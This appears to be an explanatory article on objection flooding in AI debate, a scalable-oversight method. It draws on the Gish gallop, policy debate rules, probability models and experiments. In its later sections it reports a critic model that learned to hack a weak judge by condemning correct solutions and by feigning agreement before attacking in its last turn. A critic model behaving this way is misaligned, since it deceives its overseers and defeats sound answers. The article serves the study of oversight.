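# Objection flooding against an honest defender in AI debate

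## What is objection flooding in a debate between AIs?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work a person cannot easily check. One AI system, the defender, proposes or upholds an answer, and another, the critic, attacks it. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who wins. Objection flooding is a tactic in which the critic raises more objections than an honest defender can rebut within the debate's limits, which can make a correct answer lose. In public debates, the same tactic is called the Gish gallop, after the American creationist Duane Gish.

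### Why a second AI might check the first

Human feedback can steer an AI system only if the person giving it can tell good work from bad. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) starts from the worry that people will find this hard once AI systems match or exceed them on a wide range of tasks. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of how an overseer with limited time and knowledge can evaluate and steer a more capable system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds the condition that the evaluation must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

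Some faults are not visible in the finished work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of a data analysis in which someone calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and picks the most surprising one. The instructions may not have forbidden this, and a reader of the final report would see the surprising result without knowing how many others were calculated.

In a more ordinary case, a company asks an AI system to plan how to move its customer records to a new database. Engineers will copy the tables, keep the two databases in sync for a week, compare them row by row, and then switch the website over, with the old database on standby. The plan is correct. The operations manager who has to approve it can follow any single step once somebody explains it, but she could not have written the plan and would not notice a missing step. A second AI system, as capable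 as the first, might notice. If the plan lost every order placed during the switch, the second system could point to the step responsible, and the manager would only have to check that step instead of the whole plan.

### The debate game of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game. They began by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others they can't demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the work may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to see, so a second system has to point it out. That objection may also be mistaken, so somebody has to be able to point out the mistake, and so on until the judge has enough to decide.

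In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), and each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning. The judge's instructions could simply be to reward whoever "said the most useful true thing". Later researchers often give the debaters fixed roles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, a proposer writes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it.

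Irving and colleagues illustrate how a debate proceeds with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the first three statements could have reached the wrong answer. The debaters don't list every consideration about Alaska and Bali, because strong players are supposed to pick the single line of argument that decides the question. A debater who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

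The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small test of the game, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. Two debaters saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random, and the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the debaters chose them. Neither debater could flood the other, because they could not lie about a pixel and each revealed exactly three. The liar also had to name its false digit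 at the start of those games. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest debater's share fell to 74.4%. A critic with forty objections is in a similar position to that freer liar, since it wins if the judge accepts any one of them.

Debate is primarily a way to train AI systems. The debaters play against copies of themselves, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) strengthens the strategies that win. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. But people can also use a debate to review a single answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual situation at deployment as a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as the operations manager must do.

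In a review, a successful flood leads the company to reject or delay one sound plan. In training, the critic is rewarded for winning, so it learns to flood again, and the defender learns that a correct plan does not earn a reward. Some evidence already supports the worry about training. In preliminary runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a critic with no length limit soon dominated the game through wordiness. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still counts the exploitation of judges in debate training as an open problem.

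### What the central claim leaves open

Suppose first that the migration plan is bad and the defender is lying about it. An honest critic then needs only one true objection that the manager can check. If refuting is easier than lying, the critic has the advantage. Most of the hope for debate concerns this case.

Now suppose that the plan is good and the critic is lying. The claim should favour the defender on any single false objection, which the defender only has to refute. But it doesn't establish who has the advantage when the critic makes forty false objections and the defender has room to refute only a handful.

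The mathematical version of the game makes the burden on the defender plain. Write *q* for the question, *x* for the defender's statement, *y* for the critic's reply and *H* for the judge's verdict, with 1 for the defender and 0 for the critic. In a debate of two statements, the defender can win if

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

or in words, if there is some statement *x* that prevails against every possible reply *y*. A lying defender loses as soon as one good reply exists. An honest defender has to survive all of them, and a list of forty invented faults is one of the possible replies. In the theory this costs the defender nothing, because the judge never errs and so gives the right verdict whatever the critic has said. With more rounds the formula gains more alternations, and Irving and colleagues show that a debate of polynomially many steps can settle any problem in PSPACE, the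 class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They are frank about what the result leaves out: its judges are limited but free of error, and its debaters have unlimited computing power. An operations manager with forty objections in front of her and a meeting at three o'clock is some way from that ideal.

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, a debater need only show a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. A defender would therefore have to refute only one of the forty objections. Competitive debaters, by contrast, are penalized for each argument they fail to answer, which is why some of them learn to speak very fast. But the 2018 rule works only if the judge follows it, and Irving and colleagues suspected that people would find it unintuitive. If a critic makes one emotionally convincing point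 and one weaker point, and the defender shows the weaker one to be misleading, the judge may still believe the other.

### The Gish gallop

Public debaters met this difficulty long before anyone proposed AI debate. The anthropologist Eugenie Scott (1994) coined the phrase "Gish Gallop" in *Debates and the Globetrotters*, where she urged scientists not to debate creationists on stage. She directed the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. The phrase refers to Duane Gish, a biochemist who became vice-president of the Institute for Creation Research in 1971. According to NCSE's obituary, *Duane T. Gish dies*, he boasted of more than three hundred debates and delivered arguments rapidly on widely varying topics. Scott complained that the format let him talk for 45 minutes or an hour and make more errors than an opponent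 could hope to refute. In *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) called him the gallop's "most avid practitioner". The technique predates him and is as old as debate itself, according to *Gish gallop* (2024), a short history of the phrase.

The gallop works because a false claim usually takes less time to state than to refute. In Scott's example, a creationist tells the audience in one sentence that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous palaeontologist, has said that the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain that Gould was discussing how fast evolution happens, not whether it happens, and why a scientist's fame does not settle a question. Some of the audience may need a lesson in basic biology before either point makes sense. The programmer Alberto Brandolini later put the ratio at an order of magnitude, though his "law" is an adage rather than a measurement.

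Scott's observation is compatible with the central claim of the 2018 game because the two concern different kinds of difficulty. Scott found that lies took less time to tell than to refute on a stage where the opponent had to sit and listen. Irving and colleagues hope that lying successfully is harder than refuting a lie when a strong opponent can press the liar, statement by statement, towards something the judge can check. Scott's article supports both accounts. On the radio, where she could break in and ask Gish whether his claim implied something plainly untrue, she had no trouble showing the fault. She always turned down invitations to formal debates, in which the scientist has to keep quiet while the creationist talks. If a formal debate had to happen, she recommended ten minutes on one agreed topic, five minutes of rebuttal and two of reply, and she reported that the Institute for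 Creation Research refused to debate whenever anyone offered those terms.

It is hard to say how much of Gish's success came from the number of his claims. An opinion article in Scientific American, *Trump’s ‘Gish Gallop’ Debate Tactic Comes from Creationists* (2024), blames the few minutes that opponents had to reply. *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994) is an eyewitness account of a debate at Kutztown University that fits this explanation less well. The astronomer Carlson Chambliss answered very few of Gish's claims, but he had spent his own opening hour attacking the physics of a different creationist, using illegible slides. Much of the audience had apparently come by bus from nearby churches, and it liked Gish's jokes. Trott attributes the unanswered claims to Chambliss's ignorance of a presentation that Gish gave every time, so better preparation might have helped him more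 than another half-hour. A debate between AI systems lacks such an audience, but it still limits how much each side can say, and its judge knows less than the debaters.

### Forty objections to a sound plan

In the database migration example, the critic might respond to the correct plan with a list of forty possible faults. It might claim that the new database will garble accented names, that the copying will lock the orders table, that timestamps will shift by an hour, that the backup will not restore, and so on through thirty-six more. All of these faults occur in real migrations, but this plan has none of them. Each is a spurious objection, one that identifies no real flaw in the answer.

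Suppose an objection takes fifteen words to state and seventy-five to rebut, because the defender has to find the relevant step and explain how it prevents the fault. (The numbers are invented, but the claim that rebutting takes more words than objecting is Scott's.) If each side has 600 words, the critic can raise forty objections, which would take 3,000 words to rebut in full. The defender can answer only eight, so thirty-two are unanswered when the manager decides. Doubling both allowances does not help if the critic can think of forty more objections, because the defender then answers sixteen and leaves sixty-four.

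Whether objections amount to a flood depends on the debate's limits as much as on their number. Forty objections are only tedious if the defender has 3,000 words and the judge will read them, but five may be too many if the defender has a single paragraph. A critic can flood a debate without intending harm. It may be over-cautious and sincerely suspect forty faults, or it may produce long lists only because they won in training. In both cases, the defender faces the same problem as if the critic had made the faults up.

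Flooding differs from a single strong but false objection. Suppose the critic says only that orders placed during the switch will vanish, and gives a detailed and plausible account of how. The defender can use all 600 words to reply. If the manager still sides with the critic, she has misjudged an argument she heard in full, and a longer reply might not have changed her mind. In a flood, she may be able to recognize every objection as false given its rebuttal, but she never gets most of the rebuttals. Flooding also differs from an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither debater can find the faulty step. The flooded defender could rebut any one of the objections and lacks only the room to rebut them all.

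Long lists can be accurate, too. In Robin Abcarian's column *Why no one should ever debate Trump or RFK Jr* (2023), Scott defined the gallop as pouring out more information, "accurate or not", than an opponent can refute in the time available. She recalled the cell biologist Kenneth Miller using the method against Gish himself, in a debate that NCSE places in Tucson on 12 February 1982. Miller quickly listed one reason after another why science did not support creationism. Gish protested that this was unfair and demanded more time, but the moderator refused. The history *Gish gallop* uses a separate name, "squid ink", for a torrent of accurate and relevant points.

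In AI debate, objection flooding concerns cases where the defender's answer is correct. If the migration plan really has forty faults, a critic who lists them is doing what the overseer wants, and the defender cannot rebut them. An objection can also be literally true without identifying a flaw. For example, "The plan does not name an engineer to call at night" may be accurate, but this is not a flaw if the company has a rota for that.

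If a critic lists thirty-nine invented faults and one real one, the plan should be rejected. But a manager who watches the defender refute the first eight objections may well approve it, because the invented faults have hidden the real one. She cannot tell from a list's length whether it contains real faults, and a rule that penalized long lists would also penalize a critic who had found forty real ones.

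## When do many weak objections defeat a correct answer?

A flood of objections may win or achieve nothing, depending on how the judge treats the ones the defender didn't get to. She can accept them, ignore them, or treat each one as uncertain evidence.

### A debate with 250 words a side

In a smaller version of the migration debate, again with invented numbers, each side has 250 words, an objection takes 25 words, and a rebuttal takes 100. The plan is correct, so every objection to it is spurious. The critic can raise ten objections, but the defender can rebut only two, so eight are unanswered when the manager decides.

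More generally, if each side has *W* words, an objection takes *a* words and a rebuttal takes *b*, then the critic raises *W*/*a* objections and the defender rebuts *W*/*b* of them. The share left unanswered is

1 − *a*/*b*

which here comes to three quarters before rounding. The total *W* has dropped out, which is why doubling both allowances did not help the defender earlier. The critic's advantage would vanish, though, if it too needed 100 words for each objection, say to explain which step fails and how.

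The model assumes that every objection needs its own rebuttal, which is often too pessimistic. Four of the ten objections might rest on the mistaken belief that the company cannot go back once it has switched the website over. A single reminder that the old database stays on standby would answer all four. Competitive debaters call this grouping. David Cheshier, then director of debate at Georgia State University, recommended it around 2003 in a column for students who face very fast opponents. Litigators do something similar. In *Argument Talk*, a column on legal advocacy, Garner quotes a San Francisco lawyer who tries to frame the question so that many opposing arguments share the same fatal flaw. To overwhelm the defender, the objections must therefore be varied as well as numerous. A defender with room for only two rebuttals can answer ten objections that rest on two mistakes, but would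 leave eight unanswered if all ten were unrelated.

### If silence counts as agreement

Suppose the manager treats every unanswered objection as conceded and rejects the plan over a single conceded fault. The plan then fails at the first objection the defender cannot get to. In the model this is the third objection, so the critic needs only 75 of its 250 words. The objections don't have to be plausible either, since nobody examines the one that decides the debate.

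School and college debaters in the United States compete under a version of this rule. The closest parallel to AI debate is policy debate, in which one team of two proposes a plan and another team of two attacks it. *Debate 101* (Smelko and Smelko, 2013), a National Speech & Debate Association textbook, lists the lines of attack, which include showing that the plan would create new problems. If a team fails to answer an argument, it has "dropped" the argument, and the judge treats it as conceded (Garner). One tournament's *General Debate Judge Guide* instructs judges to consider a dropped argument true even if they disagree with it. A debater who misses the first opportunity to answer cannot return to the point in a later speech. The rule rewards fast delivery, which debaters call "spreading".

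The timetable adds to the pressure on the team with the plan. Each debater gives an eight-minute opening speech and a five-minute rebuttal, according to Smelko and Smelko. The attacking team gives the last opening speech and the first rebuttal, so it speaks for thirteen minutes, with a break for cross-examination, before the team with the plan gets five minutes to reply. Cheshier writes that a fast attacking team may make its opponents answer fifteen major arguments instead of the usual five or six. It may also open with ten separate positions and later abandon all except those that received the thinnest answers. He recalls judges who explained a defeat by saying "you dropped the third answer!", and he compares the result to a tragedy of the commons, because each debater gains by speaking faster and no single judge gains by discouraging it.

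The tactic has spread beyond policy debate to Lincoln-Douglas debate, a one-on-one format. Baldwin complained of Lincoln-Douglas debaters who read out lists of trivial objections written by their coaches, hoping that an opponent would leave one unanswered for lack of time.

Tournament judges have a safeguard against trivial objections. Under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a team that drops an argument loses that argument but not necessarily the round, and a team has to show that the arguments it is winning matter more than the ones it is losing. NCFCA, an American debate league, similarly tells judges of its value debates that a team can drop a lesser argument without necessarily losing. Under such a rule, the manager could accept the complaint that the migration plan doesn't name an engineer to call at night and still approve the plan. But a critic who understands the rule will fill its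 list with catastrophic claims, such as that every order placed during the switch will vanish. The rule would not help against that claim, because it outweighs everything else once the manager has accepted it.

Some judges also ask for a minimum of substance. In *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of judges' statements for a tournament, one judge writes that a barely developed argument may fail to persuade even if the other side doesn't answer it. This increases the effort needed to make an objection, which is the quantity that matters in the model.

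Cheshier doubts that speed alone wins debates. He thinks a fast opponent mostly exposes poor preparation, and a slower team can do well by giving its four best answers instead of all fifteen it has prepared. That is good advice for students who meet the same arguments at every tournament, but a capable AI defender may already know the best answer to each objection, and in the model it still has room for only two answers.

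### If silence counts for nothing

At the other extreme, the manager could ignore any unanswered objection, reasoning that the defender might have refuted it with more space. The eight unanswered objections would then not count against the correct plan, and it would pass.

A bad plan also gets approved under the manager's policy. Suppose the plan really does lose every order placed during the switch. An honest critic raises only this objection and spends its whole allowance showing the manager the faulty step. The defender says nothing about it, so the objection lapses and the manager approves a plan that will cost the company a day's sales. She would also approve a plan with forty real faults, as long as the defender never mentioned any of them.

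A milder policy would excuse unanswered objections only when the defender had run out of words, but a dishonest defender can run out on purpose. If the critic raises the lost orders together with two smaller worries, the defender can spend its 250 words on the smaller worries and claim it had no space to address the lost orders. The excuse fails only when the critic raises so few objections that the defender clearly had room to answer them all.

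Debate researchers want a good protocol to be both complete and sound. Completeness means that a debater can successfully defend a true answer, and soundness means that a false answer loses to an honest critic. A judge who treats unanswered objections as conceded gives up completeness, because a flood of objections then defeats a correct answer. If she ignores unanswered objections, she gives up soundness.

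### If the judge weighs the critic's record

Between these extremes, the manager can treat an unanswered objection as evidence and ask how often objections from this critic turn out to be right. Suppose that one plan in five has a serious fault. Past reviews show that this critic raises ten objections against every plan it sees, and that when there is a fault, exactly one of the ten identifies it. Only one in fifty of its objections is therefore sound. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, tells the manager what to conclude when ten objections arrive:

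P(fault | ten objections) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

The two 1s are the chance that the critic raises ten objections if the plan is faulty and the chance that he does so if it is sound. Since they are equal, they cancel, and the manager is as suspicious as she was before the debate.

Two successful rebuttals don't change this. An honest defender can refute any two of the ten objections, and a dishonest one will choose two of the nine spurious ones. Either way, the manager sees two objections refuted and eight left standing, so she learns nothing about which kind of defender she has. The chance of a fault is still 20%, or 2.5% for each of the eight remaining objections.

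Now suppose that the same ten objections come from a more selective critic, one that raises ten objections against 60% of faulty plans and only 5% of sound ones. The calculation becomes

P(fault | ten objections) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

and the manager should probably reject the plan. The number of objections is evidence only to the extent that the critic raises more of them when something is wrong. If it always objects, the number is worthless.

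This is the most reasonable of the three policies, but the judge has to know the critic's record, and a new critic has none. In training the record also goes out of date, because the critic keeps changing. Once the judge has learned to trust a selective critic's long lists, the critic can win by sending long lists against sound plans too, at least until she notices. The calculation also leaves her with a one-in-five chance of a serious fault, which may be more than the company can accept. She has kept the flood from misleading her, but she hasn't learned anything from the debate. To do better she has to read the eight objections and look for one that points to a particular step she can check, which is the work the debate was supposed to save her.

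Courts lean towards this policy. Garner asked experienced advocates when a litigator can leave an opponent's point unanswered. Jonathan Massey, who had won the National Debate Tournament in 1985, said that as a young lawyer he used to tell judges what the other side had failed to rebut, but this never seemed to help. He came to think that most judges are reluctant to decide a case on an unanswered argument because the public has a strong interest in correct decisions, which also affect people outside the case. The manager is in a similar position, since a wrong decision hurts her customers.

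Courts also use the burden of proof. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, told Garner that a party without the burden may say little or nothing when its opponent has plainly failed to prove its case. By that rule, someone defending the migration plan would not need to answer a bare assertion that timestamps will shift by an hour until the critic gave a reason to believe it. But Edwards added that if a party ignores an important factual claim, a court may well call the claim "uncontested", though not necessarily "conceded". Another lawyer in the column thought it was unsafe to ignore any argument, however weak, because he doubted that busy judges without specialist knowledge would sort the good points from the bad. The same doubt applies to an operations manager, who is at least as busy and knows less about databases than a judge knows about law.

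In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI wrote their own rule for handling objections while using people to simulate debates between AI systems. *Writeup* describes debates about tricky physics problems in which one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. In the earliest, free-form debates, judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had addressed. The later rules made each debater say whether they conceded or challenged an objection. If a debater conceded, the judge was to assume that she would more likely than not have accepted the objection after a full debate. This is close to the tournament rule, except that a debater could challenge an objection simply by saying so, without first finding room for a rebuttal. Barnes and colleagues also mention a colleague's concern that attack might be easier than defence, a problem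 already known from policy debate. They tried to balance the roles by having both sides make a case and attack the other's.

### If the defender can answer everything

So far the defender has lost for lack of space. Suppose now that it has unlimited space and rebuts every objection correctly. The manager reads each rebuttal and nearly always agrees with it, but one time in fifty she sides with the critic by mistake. If her mistakes are independent of one another, and a single upheld objection is enough to sink the plan, then after fifty objections

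P(correct plan fails) = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A judge who rules correctly on 98% of individual objections therefore rejects a correct plan nearly two-thirds of the time. With ten objections the chance of rejection is 18%, and with thirty-five it is just over half. The table gives the chance that a correct plan is rejected by a more accurate judge and by a less accurate one.

| Rebutted objections the judge wrongly upholds | 10 objections | 50 objections | 200 objections |
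|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

Barnes and colleagues wanted their judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading. To reach 90% against fifty objections, the manager could misjudge no more than about one objection in 475. At the word counts used above, fifty objections and their rebuttals would total 6,250 words, so she would have to read at least 625 words a minute to finish in time.

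The result may be less severe in practice, because the calculation assumes that the manager's mistakes are independent. If they have a common cause, such as a bad day or a general distrust of the defender, they tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one mistake is lower. In the extreme case where she gets either all fifty verdicts right or all fifty wrong, a correct plan fails only 2% of the time. Her error rate should also fall as she learns, since seeing forty objections fail gives her good reason to doubt the next ten.

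If the critic learns, though, systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the manager is always wrong about 2% of the kinds of objection and always right about the rest. A list of fifty objections of different kinds then has about a 64% chance of including one that fools her. Once training has shown the critic which one worked, the critic can win every debate with that objection alone. Winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right is called judge hacking, and flooding is an efficient way to search for such errors.

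The manager could protect a correct plan by requiring more than one upheld objection before she rejects it. If she requires two, the chance that fifty spurious objections defeat the plan falls from 64% to 26%. But she would then accept a plan with a single fatal fault even if an honest critic found it, and many bad plans, such as the migration that loses a day's orders, have only one.

### Do people count arguments or judge them?

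The manager in these examples follows a policy, but real judges may not. Psychologists have long studied whether people respond to the number of arguments or to their quality. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) compared messages with three arguments to messages with nine. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that readers who seemed to be judging by a rule of thumb agreed more with the nine-argument messages. Such readers often miss differences in quality, because noticing them takes careful assessment of the content. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* concludes from the research of the period that more arguments seem to work better on people with little stake in the issue, while for people with a large stake the effect depends on how good the arguments are.

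The effect has not been easy to reproduce. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports its own comparison of nine arguments with three. Some students had a stake in the issue because they could vote on the questions in their final examination. The arguments were of moderate quality, and neither their number nor the students' stake had a significant effect by itself. An earlier experiment, in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), found the reverse pattern. Participants read either two arguments or six, and those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six. The number made no difference to the others, who were influenced by whether they found the author likable. The two patterns are compatible if Chaiken's six arguments were good, since careful readers should be more impressed by six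 good reasons than by two.

A flood of objections can work even on a judge who cares about the answer. The operations manager has a large stake in the migration and will read carefully, but careful reading helps her only if she can tell a good objection from a bad one. People use AI debate when the judge cannot easily do that. If she doesn't understand half of the objections, she may end up relying on their number.

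More recently, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They randomly assigned each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. They measured opinions on a hundred-point scale and counted the claims in each conversation that could be fact-checked.

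Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. It also produced the most claims, and across the strategies each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. But the claims were less accurate. When OpenAI's GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) used this strategy, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation rose from fewer than ten to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

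In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, false claims seem to have persuaded people about as well as true ones. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect after controlling for the total number of claims. A critic facing a correct plan has no real faults to list, so it can raise many objections only by making faults up, and this result suggests that it would lose little persuasiveness by doing so.

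*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) finds that the number of claims predicts persuasion for both human and AI persuaders, and attributes much of the AI's advantage to the amount of information it can supply. Its analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from five claims to ten has the same estimated effect as going from ten to twenty. If objections work the same way, each additional one adds less than the one before.

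These studies measured political opinions, which have no correct answer to reject, and nobody was present to contradict the AI. A debate has an opponent, but in a flood the opponent leaves most objections unanswered, so for those the manager is in much the same position as the people in the experiments. The effect might still be modest. At 0.3 points per claim, eight unanswered objections would shift her by about 2.4 points out of a hundred, which would change her decision only if she was already close to undecided. The tournament rule has a far stronger effect, since any one of the eight could defeat the plan.

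## Have critics won this way in experiments?

Critics have won against correct answers in experiments, but nobody seems to have shown that they did it by raising more objections than the defender could rebut. In the clearest case, from 2026, a critic in training learned to attack every solution harshly and, when the rules allowed, to save its attack until the defender could no longer reply. In earlier debates between people, the dishonest side did more damage by dodging objections than by raising them.

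### Debates between people

Before Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI wrote their 2019 rules on conceding and challenging objections, they let debaters argue freely in statements of up to 350 characters. One of their favorite physics questions was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The debaters understood such questions well, but the judges found them confusing. The team had planned to collect verdicts from online workers, but the workers rushed, so it found better judges and let them question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a smart and motivated judge spent about an hour on one.

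The dishonest debaters were good at diverting attention. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water would still stay level if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then posed a new question. Barnes and colleagues read this as playing for time and trying to take control of the debate. Judges lost track of objections, so a debater could ignore an awkward question with effectively no penalty, which protected the wrong answer. The dishonest debater's new question resembles flooding in one respect, since it took a few words to ask and would have taken many more to answer.

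Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was the colleague who worried that attack might be easier than defence. Barnes and colleagues noticed signs of the opposite. Sometimes the dishonest debater broke the problem down in a persuasive but misleading way, and the honest debater could only attack the result. The honest debater seemed to do worse in those debates than in ones where they built a case themselves. Barnes and colleagues don't report how often either side won. They had dropped statistical comparisons so that they could revise the rules faster, and they soon replaced free-form debate with a structured version.

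Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges. Twelve came from New York University's debate team, so they knew how to overwhelm an opponent and might have been expected to try. In each debate, two debaters defended different answers to a question about a science fiction story that the judge had not read, with up to 750 characters a turn. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of cases when they heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

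The researchers then looked for the causes of the roughly two dozen wrong verdicts. In 46% of these debates the honest debater had left important evidence unused, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. None of their categories describes a debater who faced too many objections. The closest covers honest debaters who failed to respond to their opponent, and it applies to 21%, or about five debates. Lack of room is not an obvious explanation, because the two debaters together used an average of only 1,319 of their 1,500 characters per round. The format also discouraged flooding, because each side had its own answer to defend and every extra objection left fewer characters for doing so.

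### A critic that learned to win

A model in training gets thousands of chances to learn what works on a particular judge, far more than the few a human debater gets. In July 2026, researchers described an experiment in which a defender and a critic trained against each other on competition mathematics. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a widely used collection with known answers. The researchers could check the judge's verdicts against those answers, which the judge never saw.

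In the two-turn version, the defender wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, and the judge decided. The four-turn version added a rebuttal from the defender and a final response from the critic, so the critic spoke last in both. Each speech was limited to 768 tokens (word fragments), a little under 600 English words. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one.

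For comparison, the team trained one defender without a critic, rewarding whatever the judge accepted, and another whose reward depended on the true answer. They expected the first to do worst and the second to do best. With the weak judge, both versions of debate performed between these two, and the defender's solutions to new problems became more accurate during training. When the Qwen model also served as the judge, all four runs improved by similar amounts. That judge could already distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could help little.

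Meanwhile, in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdict and the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a smaller extent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* sums up the experiment by saying that accuracy in mathematics rose and the debaters learned to hack the judge.

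The researchers read the transcripts and found that the critic was winning because it had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, repeatedly calling the work incomplete or short of a full proof. These objections are spurious when the solution is correct, and they are hard to rebut briefly because they don't point to a particular step. A MATH problem usually asks for an answer, not a formal proof, so a complaint about missing rigour may be literally true without identifying a flaw.

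In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to deceive the defender about its intentions. In its first speech, it said that the solution appeared correct. The defender used its only rebuttal to respond to this agreement, and the critic then declared the solution wrong in its final speech. Unlike in a flood, the defender had room to reply, but the critic needed only one objection, which it made after the defender's last turn.

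It may seem odd that the defender kept improving while the judge rejected more of its correct work. The training method helps to explain this. It compared eight attempts at the same problem and rewarded each according to how far it did better or worse than their average. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *a* the chance that the judge accepts a correct one, and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. On average, a correct attempt then beats the group's average by

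(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the attempts are correct and that the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate for correct attempts is still 4 percentage points above the average, and the rate for wrong ones is 4 points below it, so the defender still learns to prefer correct solutions. Only the difference between the two rates matters. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the difference would be zero and the defender would learn nothing.

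The researchers suggest that such a protocol might be acceptable to someone who only wants a defender that writes good solutions. It would not help the operations manager, who needs a verdict on one plan, because a rejection gives her almost no information when the judge rejects most correct plans.

The evidence is limited. The published curves come from a single random seed, so another run might look different. The team spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for training without a critic, and it did not test the effect of telling the debaters in their prompts to seek the truth. It also did not compare the results with those from a critic that stays fixed while the defender trains. All the problems came from one dataset with clear-cut answers. The researchers find the gain in accuracy encouraging but do not claim that one method beats another. They consider the judge hacking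 possibly the more important result, since they saw it with both judges. They attribute it mainly to a reward that gives the critic no reason to be honest and to the fact that the critic speaks last.

### Selecting attacks without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied similar debates without training the debaters. It had a model write many arguments and then selected the ones that worked best on the judge, a method called best-of-N. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 52,000 pieces of text and cost about $500. A weaker judge then estimated the probability that each solution was correct based on what the debaters had said about it.

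To imitate a critic under pressure to win, the researchers supposed that it draws *m* critiques at random from a pool of *M* and uses the most damaging one. If they rank the critiques from 1 (least damaging) to *M* (most damaging), the critic uses the one with rank *r* with probability

(*r*/*M*)^*m* − ((*r* − 1)/*M*)^*m*

The left-hand term is the chance that no draw is stronger than that critique, and the right-hand term subtracts the chance that every draw is weaker. With 50 critiques and ten draws, the critic uses the most damaging one about 18% of the time, compared with 2% if it chose at random. The defender scores each of its solutions by how well it survives this critic, then selects among them in the same way.

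On programming problems, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval raised approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed both trends. A rebuttal by the defender raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. Selecting more damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy overall, although the 28 questions in the main tests were too few to rule out a small effect.

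The prompts forbade these critics to concede anything, so a hostile critic does not necessarily spoil the result. However, there are reasons to expect less trouble here than in the July experiment. Selection happens separately for each question and can only choose among critiques the model already writes, whereas a critic in training can discover a tone or phrase that works on every question and use it every time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. It also measured whether the selected solutions were correct, not how often the judge rejected a correct one, so its main results would not reveal the failure seen in July.

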